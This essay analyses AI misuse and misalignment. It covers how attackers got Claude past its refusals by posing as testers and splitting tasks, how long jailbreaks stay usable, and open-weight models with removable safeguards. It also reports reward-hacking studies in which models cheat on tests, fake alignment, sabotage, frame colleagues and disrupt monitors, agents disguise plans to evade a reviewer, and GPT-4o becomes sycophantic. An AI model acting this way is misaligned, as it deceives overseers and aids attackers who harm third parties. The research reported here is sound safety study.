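If terrorists attempt a hijacking, the expected value is 72 with marshals and 28 without. If they don't, it is 80 with marshals and 100 without. Marshals are worthwhile if the probability of an attempt is above about 31%. Past hijackings could be a poor guide to that probability, since terrorists may have been deterred by the expectation of marshals. The model includes that expectation directly.

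The attacker's expectation depends on what he thinks the defender thinks, which in turn depends on what the defender thinks about him. Standard game theory avoids an endless chain by assuming that both sides know each other's aims and beliefs, or at least share the same probabilities for them. Rios and Rios Insua consider this unrealistic for terrorists, who try to hide their aims and beliefs. They continue the chain only as far as the defender has information, put a deliberately vague guess at the end, and check how much the answer depends on it.

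Past records are useful in such a model as evidence of what attackers can do and what they want. In Brown and Cox's invented record, the elite attackers chose X a thousand times and Y only 11 times, although Y was far more likely to succeed. A model based only on the chance of success would have predicted the opposite. Either the attackers wanted something else that X offered, or Y required too many resources or was too rarely possible. The defender would need to know which explanation was right to predict how they would respond to a new defence.

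Brown and Cox accept that game trees and decision trees can represent what an attacker may learn, so the two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, tried several methods on the problem of screening shipping containers for radioactive material. They found it hard to judge directly how attackers would choose, particularly because attackers adapt to defences. Methods that model the attacker's decision break this judgement into smaller ones and show how the risk shifts after each defence. Researchers are still working on the calculations. Camacho, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2025), in *Computational adversarial risk analysis for general security games*, offer a method for more complicated games and apply it to a disinformation war.

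### The three races side by side

| Question | Fixed design fault | Blind evolution | Intelligent attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the stock of faults run out? | Yes in an unchanged design, but more and more slowly | No, unless treatment kills the whole population, because mutation adds new variants | Seldom in a large product, because new code adds faults and the attacker needs only one |
| Does a fix move the next failure? | No, unless the repair introduces a new fault | Yes, over generations, towards variants that survive it | Yes, sometimes at once, towards the weakest remaining point |
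| Can the opponent anticipate the fix? | No | No | Yes |
| How quickly does a fix reach every copy? | Quickly if software can correct it, but perhaps never if owners must replace a chip | One patient at a time, and only while patients keep taking the drugs | Often over months, while the attacker studies the patch |
| Can a failure be survived and learned from? | Usually, and engineers can often reproduce it | Usually by a population, but not always by the patient | Often, if the victim notices, but the attacker learns too |

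The first three answers depend mainly on the opponent, and they determine how far a good record can be trusted. If a fixed design has run for ten years without a serious failure, most of its common faults are probably gone. The same record against an intelligent attacker is weaker evidence of safety, because the attacker may have been busy elsewhere or may have broken in without anyone noticing.

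The last two answers depend more on the product and the harm. A slow repair matters far more if thieves are using the fault every day than if it causes a wrong digit once a year. If a single failure could destroy what the defender is protecting, even a fault that never changes is dangerous, because the first failure may leave nobody able to repair it. The best policy then is to look for the worst possible failure before it happens, as if the opponent were an intelligent attacker.

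### When a race changes class

A fault can move from one column of the table to another without any change in the product. Suppose a chip has two errors. One crashes a program once a day and costs its owner $10 each time, or $3,650 a year. The other lets one program read another's private data. This happens by accident once in ten years and costs $1,000, an average of $100 a year. A manufacturer with time to fix only one should fix the crash.

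Then someone works out how to trigger the second error deliberately. If a thief does so once an hour and causes the same loss each time, the cost rises to about $8.8 million a year. The chip and its test results haven't changed, but the manufacturer's priorities are now wrong. The 28 AMD errata that Hicks and colleagues identified as security risks could become more costly in the same way.

Manufacturers can judge the risk of attack by what an attacker could gain from a fault and how many people now have the tools to search for one. A good record against accidents doesn't help them predict this risk. Once a product starts to guard money or secrets, its makers should expect to face attackers as well as accidents, even if nobody has attacked it yet.

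Brown and Cox point out that companies built power grids, pipelines and water systems when they had little reason to worry about sabotage. Decades of competition on cost then removed spare capacity, which left the systems fragile. An accident caused a huge blackout in the northeastern United States in 2003, and an attacker would look for substations whose failure could cause another.

The defender's job can also become easier. If a criminal releases a self-spreading program and then abandons it, the program can't plan or respond, so one good patch will stop it wherever owners install it. And if many criminals copy whatever worked last month without understanding why, their attacks will drift towards weak targets, much as microbes do. A defender who notices this may have some time to prepare, at least until one of the criminals starts to think ahead.

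A defender who doesn't know what kind of opponent it faces can still make failures less damaging. Brown and Cox favour systems that keep working, or recover quickly, after any severe disruption. A power company with spare transformers, for example, can restore supply sooner after either a storm or sabotage. But when the company decides where to put the spares, Brown and Cox would have it plan for the worst attack an adversary could carry out, rather than the one its experts consider most likely.

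## AI misuse as a race against people

Someone who wants to do harm with an AI system usually has to overcome the developer's attempts to withhold help, and then the people defending the target. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a report by the AI company Anthropic, describes a group that tried to do both. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed the group using its model Claude to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it.

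Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but the attackers claimed to be testing defences for legitimate security firms, and they divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as using stolen passwords to go further into a network. The attackers tried to get into about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed that they succeeded in a handful.

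The group got past the safeguards but apparently failed against most of its targets. It isn't clear why. Some of the organisations may have had good defences, but Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, including passwords that did not work.

A group that plans, disguises its requests and picks its targets is clearly an intelligent attacker, but it is harder to tell how the race will go. We compared opponents on five questions: whether the faults run out, whether a fix moves the next failure, whether the opponent can anticipate the fix, how quickly the fix reaches every copy, and whether the defender can survive a failure and learn from it. For misuse, the answers differ between the safeguards and the target, and for the safeguards they also depend on who holds the model.

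### How long safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) covers the government body's tests of leading AI models since November 2023. Testers found a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, in every system, but for some models and some kinds of request they needed more expert time than before. Finding one took minutes with one generation of models and several hours with a later one, roughly 40 times as long, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

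It was still possible to find jailbreaks, but doing so had become much harder in the better-protected systems. Protection still varied among companies, so an attacker could choose a system with weaker protection.

How much the extra hours help depends on how long each jailbreak keeps working. Suppose that an attacker looks for a new one whenever the developer blocks the old one. If the search takes T hours and a jailbreak then works for L hours, he has a working one for a share

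L/(L + T)

of the time. The table uses invented figures, with each search time about 40 times the one above it.

| Time to find a jailbreak | Developer blocks it after 10 days | Developer blocks it after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.9% | 99% |
| 7 hours | 97% | 77% |
| 280 hours | 46% | 8% |

If the developer takes ten days to notice and block each jailbreak, lengthening the search for a new one from 10 minutes to 7 hours hardly affects this attacker, and only a search of hundreds of hours hinders him much. If the developer notices and blocks each one within a day, a 7-hour search leaves the attacker without a working jailbreak for almost a quarter of the time.

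The formula assumes that the attacker waits for one jailbreak to fail before he looks for the next. An intelligent attacker can search in advance and keep a spare, so that he always has one that works. He can also share jailbreaks with others. If an expert spends seven hours finding one and passes it to 1,000 people, that is about 25 seconds of work per person, although the developer is also more likely to notice a method that so many people use. Longer search times therefore mainly hinder people who work alone and give up easily. Against a patient group, the developer needs to detect failed safeguards quickly.

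### What the developer of a served model can do

Most people use the leading models through the developer's own computers, which gives the developer advantages that software makers don't have. When the developer improves a safeguard, every user gets the change at once without installing anything. An attacker can't download the new safeguard and compare it with the old one, as he can with a software patch. He can learn about it only by sending requests and seeing how the system responds, and those requests leave a record.

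Anthropic used such records against GTG-1002. The group's sustained attacks eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the affected organisations. It then improved its classifiers, the programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic survived the failure and learned from it, but some organisations had already lost data.

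The same approach works on a larger scale. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse, and it updated its detection using an analysis of what the account owners had done. Nobody knows how many others it missed. Banned users may also move to another company's model, where Anthropic can't see them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers hiding in another way, by using stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use an AI model on the company's account. Criminals who had broken into several companies stole such keys, and one of the criminals used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a case like this, the developer's records initially link the misuse to an innocent customer.

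Anthropic reports that persistent attackers keep testing its safeguards and looking for ways around its detection, so a fix does change where the next failure occurs. It also reports that the misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its less capable models, except for one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on a better model's answers. That is encouraging, since the company put its strongest protections against hacking on its most capable models. But Anthropic is assessing its own safeguards, and it can count only the misuse it detects.

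### Copies that no update can reach

All of this depends on the developer controlling every copy. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download it. As the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains, users can then remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run the model where nobody can monitor it, and the developer can never withdraw it.

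The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. The owner of a faulty chip or an unpatched firewall usually wants the repair, even if he is slow to install it. With an open-weight model, the person who would have to install the repair may be the attacker. In the formula for total harm, repairs no longer reduce *n*, the number of copies with the fault.

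Many of these models also start with weak safeguards. The institute's testers say safeguards barely hindered them when they tried recent open-weight models on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3, a later model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, helped with attacks without objecting.

Defenders get some warning, because open-weight models have so far been less capable than the best closed models. The research organisation Epoch AI collects its estimates of this delay in *Open-weight models*, and the table shows them alongside the institute's.

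| Source of the estimate | Ability | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The institute's lower figure comes from 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The higher figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network that has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the test is better evidence of which model is ahead than of what either could do to a real company.

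The true delay may be shorter, because the institute made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. But it could also be longer, since *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month estimate for general ability, the true gap would be closer to eight months.

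A sudden advance could also widen the gap for a while. In April 2026 two served models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. The institute warned that its estimate can't be used to predict when an open-weight model will match them. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models.

The delay helps only if defenders finish their repairs in time, and many owners are already slow to patch. Epoch found that a newer version, GLM-5.3, could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for about $1,000 per exploit. Attackers can also afford to use these models heavily. At the companies' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost the institute's testers roughly $85 with either Claude model, but would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2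 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model.

### When publishing a weakness helps the defender

A researcher who discovers a new way to misuse AI has to decide whether to make it public. AI researchers argued about this in 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a model that could produce plausible false news. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security. They said attackers would soon build such a model anyway, and defenders needed to study it.

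Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, replied that these arguments work in software because of conditions that may not hold elsewhere. Attackers have a good chance of finding a software fault by themselves, so they learn less from publication. The manufacturer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the fault completely, and many computers install it automatically. This account is somewhat optimistic, since attackers now often strike before the patch is released and many owners install it late, but the contrast with other fields is still large.

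In 2003, for example, a researcher showed that someone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key. There was no cheap remedy, because owners would have had to replace their locks and give up the convenience of a master key. In biology, knowing how to make a virus may not help anyone protect people from it, as with HIV, which still has no vaccine.

Whether publishing a weakness reduces harm can depend on how quickly defenders repair it. Suppose a few attackers secretly use a weakness and do one unit of harm a month, and nobody would repair it for two years if it stayed secret. The total harm would be 24 units. Suppose also that publication multiplies the monthly harm by five until defenders finish the repair. The total would then be 10 units if the repair took two months and 60 if it took a year. With these figures, publication reduces harm only if the repair takes less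 than 4.8 months.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected many of the weaknesses that AI misuse exploits to be slow to fix because they lie in people's habits. For example, criminals once used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. A program that detects artificial voices might help, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls, and it would sometimes raise false alarms.

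Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Researchers built a program called Grover to write false news articles they could study, then used a detector to remove the articles it recognised. The remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the researchers trained the detector on many of them. This is selection, as when a drug kills all but the resistant bacteria, and an attacker with a copy of the detector can do it deliberately.

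Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research with a risk of misuse will make that misuse worse in a significant share of cases. They were writing about research in general, but their reasoning also applies to jailbreaks. If a researcher privately reports a jailbreak to the developer of a served model, the developer can block it for everyone. With an open-weight model, the developer may be able to use the report to improve the next version, but can't block the jailbreak in copies already in circulation.

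### Defending the target instead

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers rely too much on safeguards inside the model. They compare making an AI model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Whether a request is harmful often depends on what the user will do with the answer, and a malicious user can leave that out. They therefore want most of the defence against misuse to be outside the model. GTG-1002, for example, gave Claude a series of routine tasks and never the whole plan. Anthropic found the group through its pattern of activity over time.

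How much a safeguard can achieve also depends on how well the attacker would do without AI. Let s be the chance that he gets past the safeguards, v the chance that his attack then succeeds, and w the chance that it succeeds without the model's help. His overall chance is

sv + (1 − s)w

Suppose v is 30% and w is 20%. If better safeguards reduce s from 90% to 10%, the attacker's overall chance of success falls only from 29% to 21%. If the target's defenders halve both v and w instead, it falls to 14.5%. But if w, his chance without AI, is only 1%, the same improvement in safeguards lowers his overall chance from 27% to about 4%, while halving v and w lowers it only to about 14%. Narayanan and Kapoor's view is therefore strongest for harms that people can already cause without much help.

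A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the system around it or the place where people use it, and that choosing between them takes skill and care. This view fits the calculation better than a general rule does. It also suits defenders who are unsure of s, v or w, since they would be unwise to depend on just one kind of measure.

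Attackers also adapt to the target's defences. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, that used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious programs. When one did, the agents rewrote the program until nothing detected it. New detection rules used to slow such groups down, because someone had to build new tools. Anthropic thinks AI has shifted the burden back to defenders, although it says that skilled attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".

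Less skilled attackers can copy such methods. Anthropic found that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated, including people working alone, and that free software now reproduces much of it. Many of these people may only be repeating what worked for somebody else. They are easier to predict than a state's spies, but there are many more of them.

### Biology, where the work is physical

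Hacking suits an AI model because nearly all the work takes place on computers, but making a dangerous virus also requires skilled laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help beginners with that work. The study gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. 77 of them, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models and the internet, while the other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

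The main test was whether participants completed the three central tasks, which 4 of the 77 in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance. These percentages are estimates of v and w in the formula above for beginners, and they provide no evidence that access to AI raised the chance of success. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn to handle living cells by watching someone do it.

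AI may still have helped people in the trial. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, although this difference too fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis combining all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

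So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main outcome. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The result on that outcome is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6, from 6.6% to about 17%.

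The trial is a limited guide to a real attack. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder. But they could work only during scheduled sessions and had four hours' training in using AI, whereas a determined group could take years and recruit a biologist. All were beginners, so the results provide little evidence of how much AI would help a trained scientist.

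The models are also out of date. They came from mid-2025, and the researchers used them without the usual safety classifiers. Open-weight models have since caught up with them in general ability. Kimi K2.6, which anyone has been able to download since April 2026, scores 151.6 on Epoch AI's overall index, and GPT-5, the highest-scoring model in the trial, scores 150.0. That index doesn't measure skill in biology, but the scores suggest that companies' safeguards on the models they host no longer control access to help of roughly this quality.

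The physical difficulty of the work protects people and, much like the laws of nature Wiener had in mind, does not respond to the attacker. It is a fairly dependable defence against beginners while it lasts. But nobody can strengthen it quickly when AI models improve, and attackers keep the skills they learn.

Harm to people is also much harder to repair than damage to a computer network. A company that survives a break-in can change its passwords and learn from the attack, but a country facing a new virus may need a long time to develop a vaccine and give it to everyone. If the virus spreads widely, many people will die before anyone can use what doctors have learned from the first cases. It is therefore more important to stop the attacker earlier, even if each safeguard only delays him. According to WDBO, an American news outlet, Anthropic has added stronger safeguards to its latest models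 to restrict biological research that people could also use to make weapons.

Some computer systems are hard to defend in time against attackers who change tactics quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a disagreement about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, apparently without a human telling them to attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open release, calls this overstated because ransomware criminals can change their tactics in a week, and a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

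Both can be right about different defenders. A technology company with its own security engineers may be able to use a new model as quickly as criminals do. A hospital may depend on old equipment that it can't switch off while patients need it. If replacing that equipment takes two years, a warning of four to seven months is too short, no matter how good the tools it can download are.

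## AI misalignment as a fault that training leaves or selects

An AI model can also do harm when its user means well, because training may have given it behaviour that its developers did not intend. This behaviour could be a leftover error that stays the same until someone repairs it, like the faulty table in the Pentium. Or training could keep producing it because it scores well, in which case another example may replace any that developers remove.

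### A flaw that every copy shares

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. After release, these stay the same until the developer trains the model again. Every copy has the same parameters, so a flaw in one copy is in all of them, and testers can study it on any copy. Most models choose their words partly at random, so testers may have to repeat a request many times to see a rare failure. But an unchanged model does not get better at evading testers from one test to the next.

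*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known fault of this kind. Researchers rewarded a program for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. Nobody could see the mistake until someone moved the coin, just as a bug goes unnoticed in a feature that testers rarely use. Once developers know of the mistake, they can vary the coin's position during training.

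Developers can also withdraw a faulty model, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or overly agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

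ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so one flaw could affect a huge number of conversations. The repair reached all those users within days because OpenAI had kept the old version and ran every copy itself.

The fault came from how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, one or more reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately.

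OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had just been trained to earn. This made it a poor way to detect whether the model had become too eager to please. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went by the favourable numbers. It later began adding such tests and promised to hold back models over behavioural problems even when the numbers look good.

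### Repairing ten known failures

If misalignment consists of fixed faults, training against a known fault should reduce it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try this on ten faults: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, hiding uncertainty, social bias, violating privacy, seeking power, giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, and reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture).

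The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Five of them worked in parallel on one fault in a small open-weight model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received a score. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could see one another's results. They were not allowed to use test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a monitoring program read their code before it ran.

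For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share closed over three to five tests of the same fault, which rewards progress on all of them. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is only 40%. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

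According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement remained when the researchers tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large. In almost every case, the models also showed less bad behaviour in Petri, a program that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. These results suggest that the training changed behaviour beyond the tests. However, the improvement did not carry over when the agents trained against only one test.

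Chen and colleagues also gave 28 people with experience in AI safety research up to eight hours each to propose ideas, and received 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because the people could not test and improve their ideas. Each automated result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, and the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But that compares the best result of each long search with an average of first attempts, and Anthropic reports that the best automated method did only 20% better than the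 best human one. The result is better evidence that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour, than that they have better ideas than people.

In another experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours repairing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The repaired model scored 65% on Petri with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise this same Petri score during the repair, so the result is weaker evidence than an improvement on hidden tests.

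*A3*, an earlier system by Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. Repair can therefore work well on faults that researchers have already described and can measure. Chen and colleagues caution that new or very rare faults have no tests, that a remedy for one fault can worsen another, and that they did not check whether their repairs survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

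*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing yet contain errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then believe they had aligned a model when they had not. This danger is greatest where people have to judge the work themselves, and smaller where a hidden test can reveal a failed repair.

The researchers flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 proposed methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a test, or they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result, but they show how pursuing a score can produce misconduct that nobody asked for.

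### What a good score can strengthen

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high rating, including cheating. Suppose a model's honest attempts at programming tasks succeed one time in ten, and one attempt in 1,000 uses a cheat that always passes. In a very simple form of training, each approach becomes more common in proportion to how often it succeeds. The ratio of cheating to honest attempts then grows tenfold in every round. The model cheats about half the time after three rounds and 91% of the time after four.

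If the model could solve nine in ten tasks honestly, cheating would have a much smaller advantage and would take about 66 rounds to reach half of all attempts. Training on hard tasks is therefore more likely to teach a model to cheat.

Suppose the original model uses a second cheat in one attempt in 100,000. If the developers block the first cheat and start again from that model, the second reaches half of all attempts after five rounds, so the repair delays the problem by only two rounds. A tester who watched 10,000 attempts by the original model would have a 90% chance of never seeing the second cheat. Drug resistance arises in much the same way.

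The example treats each cheat as separate. In a real model, one adjustment can change many kinds of behaviour, so punishing one cheat might discourage all of them, and rewarding one might encourage other bad behaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the second possibility in an experiment they published in November 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the method in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. The Anthropic researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either by training it on invented documents that described the cheats or by describing them in its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training, where the cheats worked. Finally, they tested its behaviour in situations unrelated to programming tests.

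The models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, they pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious people and committed sabotage, and the effect was strong on every test. Misalignment did not rise until the reinforcement learning, so the invented documents had not caused it by themselves. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", in which the training instructions permit the cheating so that the model doesn't learn to associate it with wrongdoing.

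Golechha and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open-weight models, because outsiders cannot examine Claude or its training tasks. In their tasks, a program could cheat by making every comparison come out as equal, stopping with a signal of success before the tests ran, or changing the test report to "passed". When the instructions described these cheats but told the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat under most training settings.

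When the models knew of the cheats only from about 70,000 invented documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often each Olmo model then behaved badly in two runs that differed only in their random starting point.

| Model | Average over six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
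| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

Much of the misbehaviour came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The comparison models had the same training with the cheats disabled. Olmo 32B was clearly worse than its comparison model, but the difference was less certain for Olmo 7B because its comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned. In two of the four models, the documents alone had increased bad behaviour before any reinforcement learning.

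Golechha and colleagues found that cheating is easy to produce, but the wider misalignment Anthropic saw appears much less consistently. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reports cheating that didn't lead to severe misalignment. The open-weight models were probably smaller than Anthropic's and had different training, and nobody yet knows which differences matter.

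The institute also studied training runs that included a penalty to keep the model close to its starting version. Unexpectedly, models in these runs still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. More generally, if developers penalise only visible misconduct, training may favour misconduct that they can't see.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

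Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. This observation, now called Goodhart's law, applies to any training that relies on an imperfect score. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial ways the regularity can break down. Only the adversarial kind requires an opponent with its own aims.

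In the regressional kind, the score is an imperfect guide. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. If half the variation in a score is random error, an answer that scores ten points above average is typically only about five points better than average. Developers can allow for this by discounting high scores.

The extremal kind is harder to predict, because the score is a good guide in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Suppose that one answer in a million makes the scoring program crash and award full marks. Someone who picks the best of 100 answers has a one in 10,000 chance of picking such an answer, but someone who picks the best of ten million will almost certainly do so. The programming cheats are similar, since passing the tests is good evidence of correct code unless the program stops before the tests run.

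A score can also be linked to quality without causing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Long answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, but a model that learns to write longer answers will not necessarily be more informative. This is the causal kind, and it fits the GPT-4o update well. Both good answers and agreement please users, and training increased the agreement.

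In the adversarial kind, the model deliberately manipulates the measure. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its models too weak to do this but warned that later ones might be able to. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that reward hacking is no longer just a collection of local bugs, partly because large models can reason about how people evaluate them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that models including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because it raises their score. Such cheating is closer to the adversarial kind than running towards the right-hand end of a level is, although a model could pursue a high score on each task without planning to resist correction.

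Developers can publish their scoring rule when dealing with the first three kinds, because nothing in the training process will study the rule in order to defeat them. They still need to check extreme cases and compare the score with other evidence of quality. If a model manipulates the measure, they may also have to hide how they check the model.

### How far the comparison with bacteria holds

Past success shapes both bacteria and models in training. But mutations are random, while developers usually train models by gradient descent, which calculates what small change to each parameter would improve the score and then makes it. A cheat that raises the score can therefore spread through a model's behaviour much faster than a useful mutation spreads through a population.

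Gradient descent improves a model's score under the current rules and cannot account for rules that developers will introduce later. Developers therefore have the leader's advantage in a leader-follower game, provided that the model itself doesn't anticipate correction.

Reinforcement learning also depends partly on chance, because training can reward a cheat only if the model tries it, just as a drug can select a mutation only if some cell carries it. Some of the models that Golechha and colleagues trained knew of the cheats only from documents, and these learned to use them only after the researchers made the models explore more widely.

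Developers have much more control than doctors. They choose the tasks and the scoring, can examine the model at any stage, and can return to saved versions, whereas a doctor cannot restore an infection to its state before treatment. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said it had increased its efforts to repair or remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour. It added that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, so developers may miss loopholes even in tasks they control.

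A developer that goes back to an earlier version loses whatever the new training had improved, and if it repeats the training with the same scoring, the fault may return.

Selection stops when training stops, but a flaw can outlast the model in which it arose. OpenAI trains new models partly on good answers written by people or by existing models. If some of those answers are subtly sycophantic and nobody notices, the next model may learn sycophancy from them. Golechha and colleagues point out that documents about reward hacking could easily end up in training data, and may have done so already. Those documents would then expose a new model to cheats that it might otherwise have had to discover.

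This is a little like bacteria passing genes to one another. We know it can happen because the Olmo models learned from documents alone. But those documents made up all the text in one stage of their training, so a few among billions of ordinary pages would probably have much less effect. Developers can also filter the text, whereas doctors have little control over which genes bacteria exchange.

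### Whether training is an adversary

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone, argues that aligning it requires a "security mindset", the habit of asking how an opponent could break a design. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of such a disaster at about 5%, disagreed in 2023. He argued that computer security is unusual because it has to deal with intelligent opponents. He thought training an AI was more like raising children, which, like most fields, doesn't involve such opponents.

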